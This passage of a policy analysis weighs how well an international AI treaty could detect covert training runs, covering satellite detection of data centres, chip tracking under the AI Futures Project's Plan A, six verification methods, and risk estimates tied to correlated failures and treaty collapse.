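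Whether a regime could stop 95 percent of attempts depends heavily on the size of the projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts and conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller ones are much easier to mistake for ordinary buildings. If a government hides its chips, nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take just over two days to pass 10²⁴ operations, which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits, and under eight months to reach California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶.

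More efficient chips will make data centers easier to hide by reducing the power they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If that continues, a site with the same computing capacity would need only about 12 megawatts in five years.

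The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Under its proposed agreement, Plan A, the United States and China would regulate their own companies and verify each other's activities, then bring in other countries with major AI programmes or chip suppliers. The group estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, so about 300,000 would remain untracked. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. But it would not need to keep pace if it could cross a fixed danger threshold. The group still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, according to *additional research for plan a*.

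A regime can also detect violations without finding buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. If each method independently missed 40 percent of violations, only 0.4 percent would escape all six. But much of the technology does not exist yet, and 6.4 percent would escape the three methods that rely on people, slightly more than the 5 percent in the example. A government that kept its staff loyal and frightened could also defeat those three at once, so the protections in a universal regime can fail together too.

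Detection also has to come early enough. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model can reveal what happened but comes too late to serve as a warning. If the regime detected 95 percent of attempts but stopped only 80 percent of those in time, the annual risk would be about 9 percent instead of 2 percent.

### The numbers that divide the two sides

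If the chance of an attempt is lower than the assumed 2 percent, both arrangements are safer and both may be unnecessary, but this does little to show which is better.

The number of capable actors matters much more. With 1,000 actors and the same 2 percent chance of an attempt, deterrence and defences alone would leave an annual risk of 86 percent. A universal regime that stopped 95 percent of attempts would still leave 63 percent. Universal coverage is much more useful before a dangerous capability spreads. People who expect capability to spread quickly therefore have good reason to want strict rules early, while those who expect it to stay with a few developers can accept a slower and looser approach.

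The two sides also disagree about how often separate protections would fail together. The ten-year risk would be 12 percent if all three layers failed together one year in a hundred, and 54 percent if they did so one year in five. Since no one has observed such a failure in AI, people's estimates depend mostly on how they expect governments to behave in a crisis and how suddenly they expect AI to improve.

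Critics of universal coverage doubt that a treaty would last. If the three layers fail together one year in ten, a universal regime that stops 95 percent of attempts is safer only if it collapses less often than about once every fourteen years. If each indispensable member has a 2 percent chance of leaving each year, the regime would collapse about once every twenty-five years with two such members, and about once every five or six years with ten.

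How long a collapse lasts may matter as much as how often one happens. With two indispensable members, the ten-year risk is 28 percent if governments restore the treaty after a year and about 40 percent if they never do, compared with 35 percent for the layers. A collapse could also leave the world in more danger than if there had been no treaty. *Plan A* cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the agreement would let "dry tinder" build up, meaning computing power that developers could quickly turn to dangerous research once the rules were gone.
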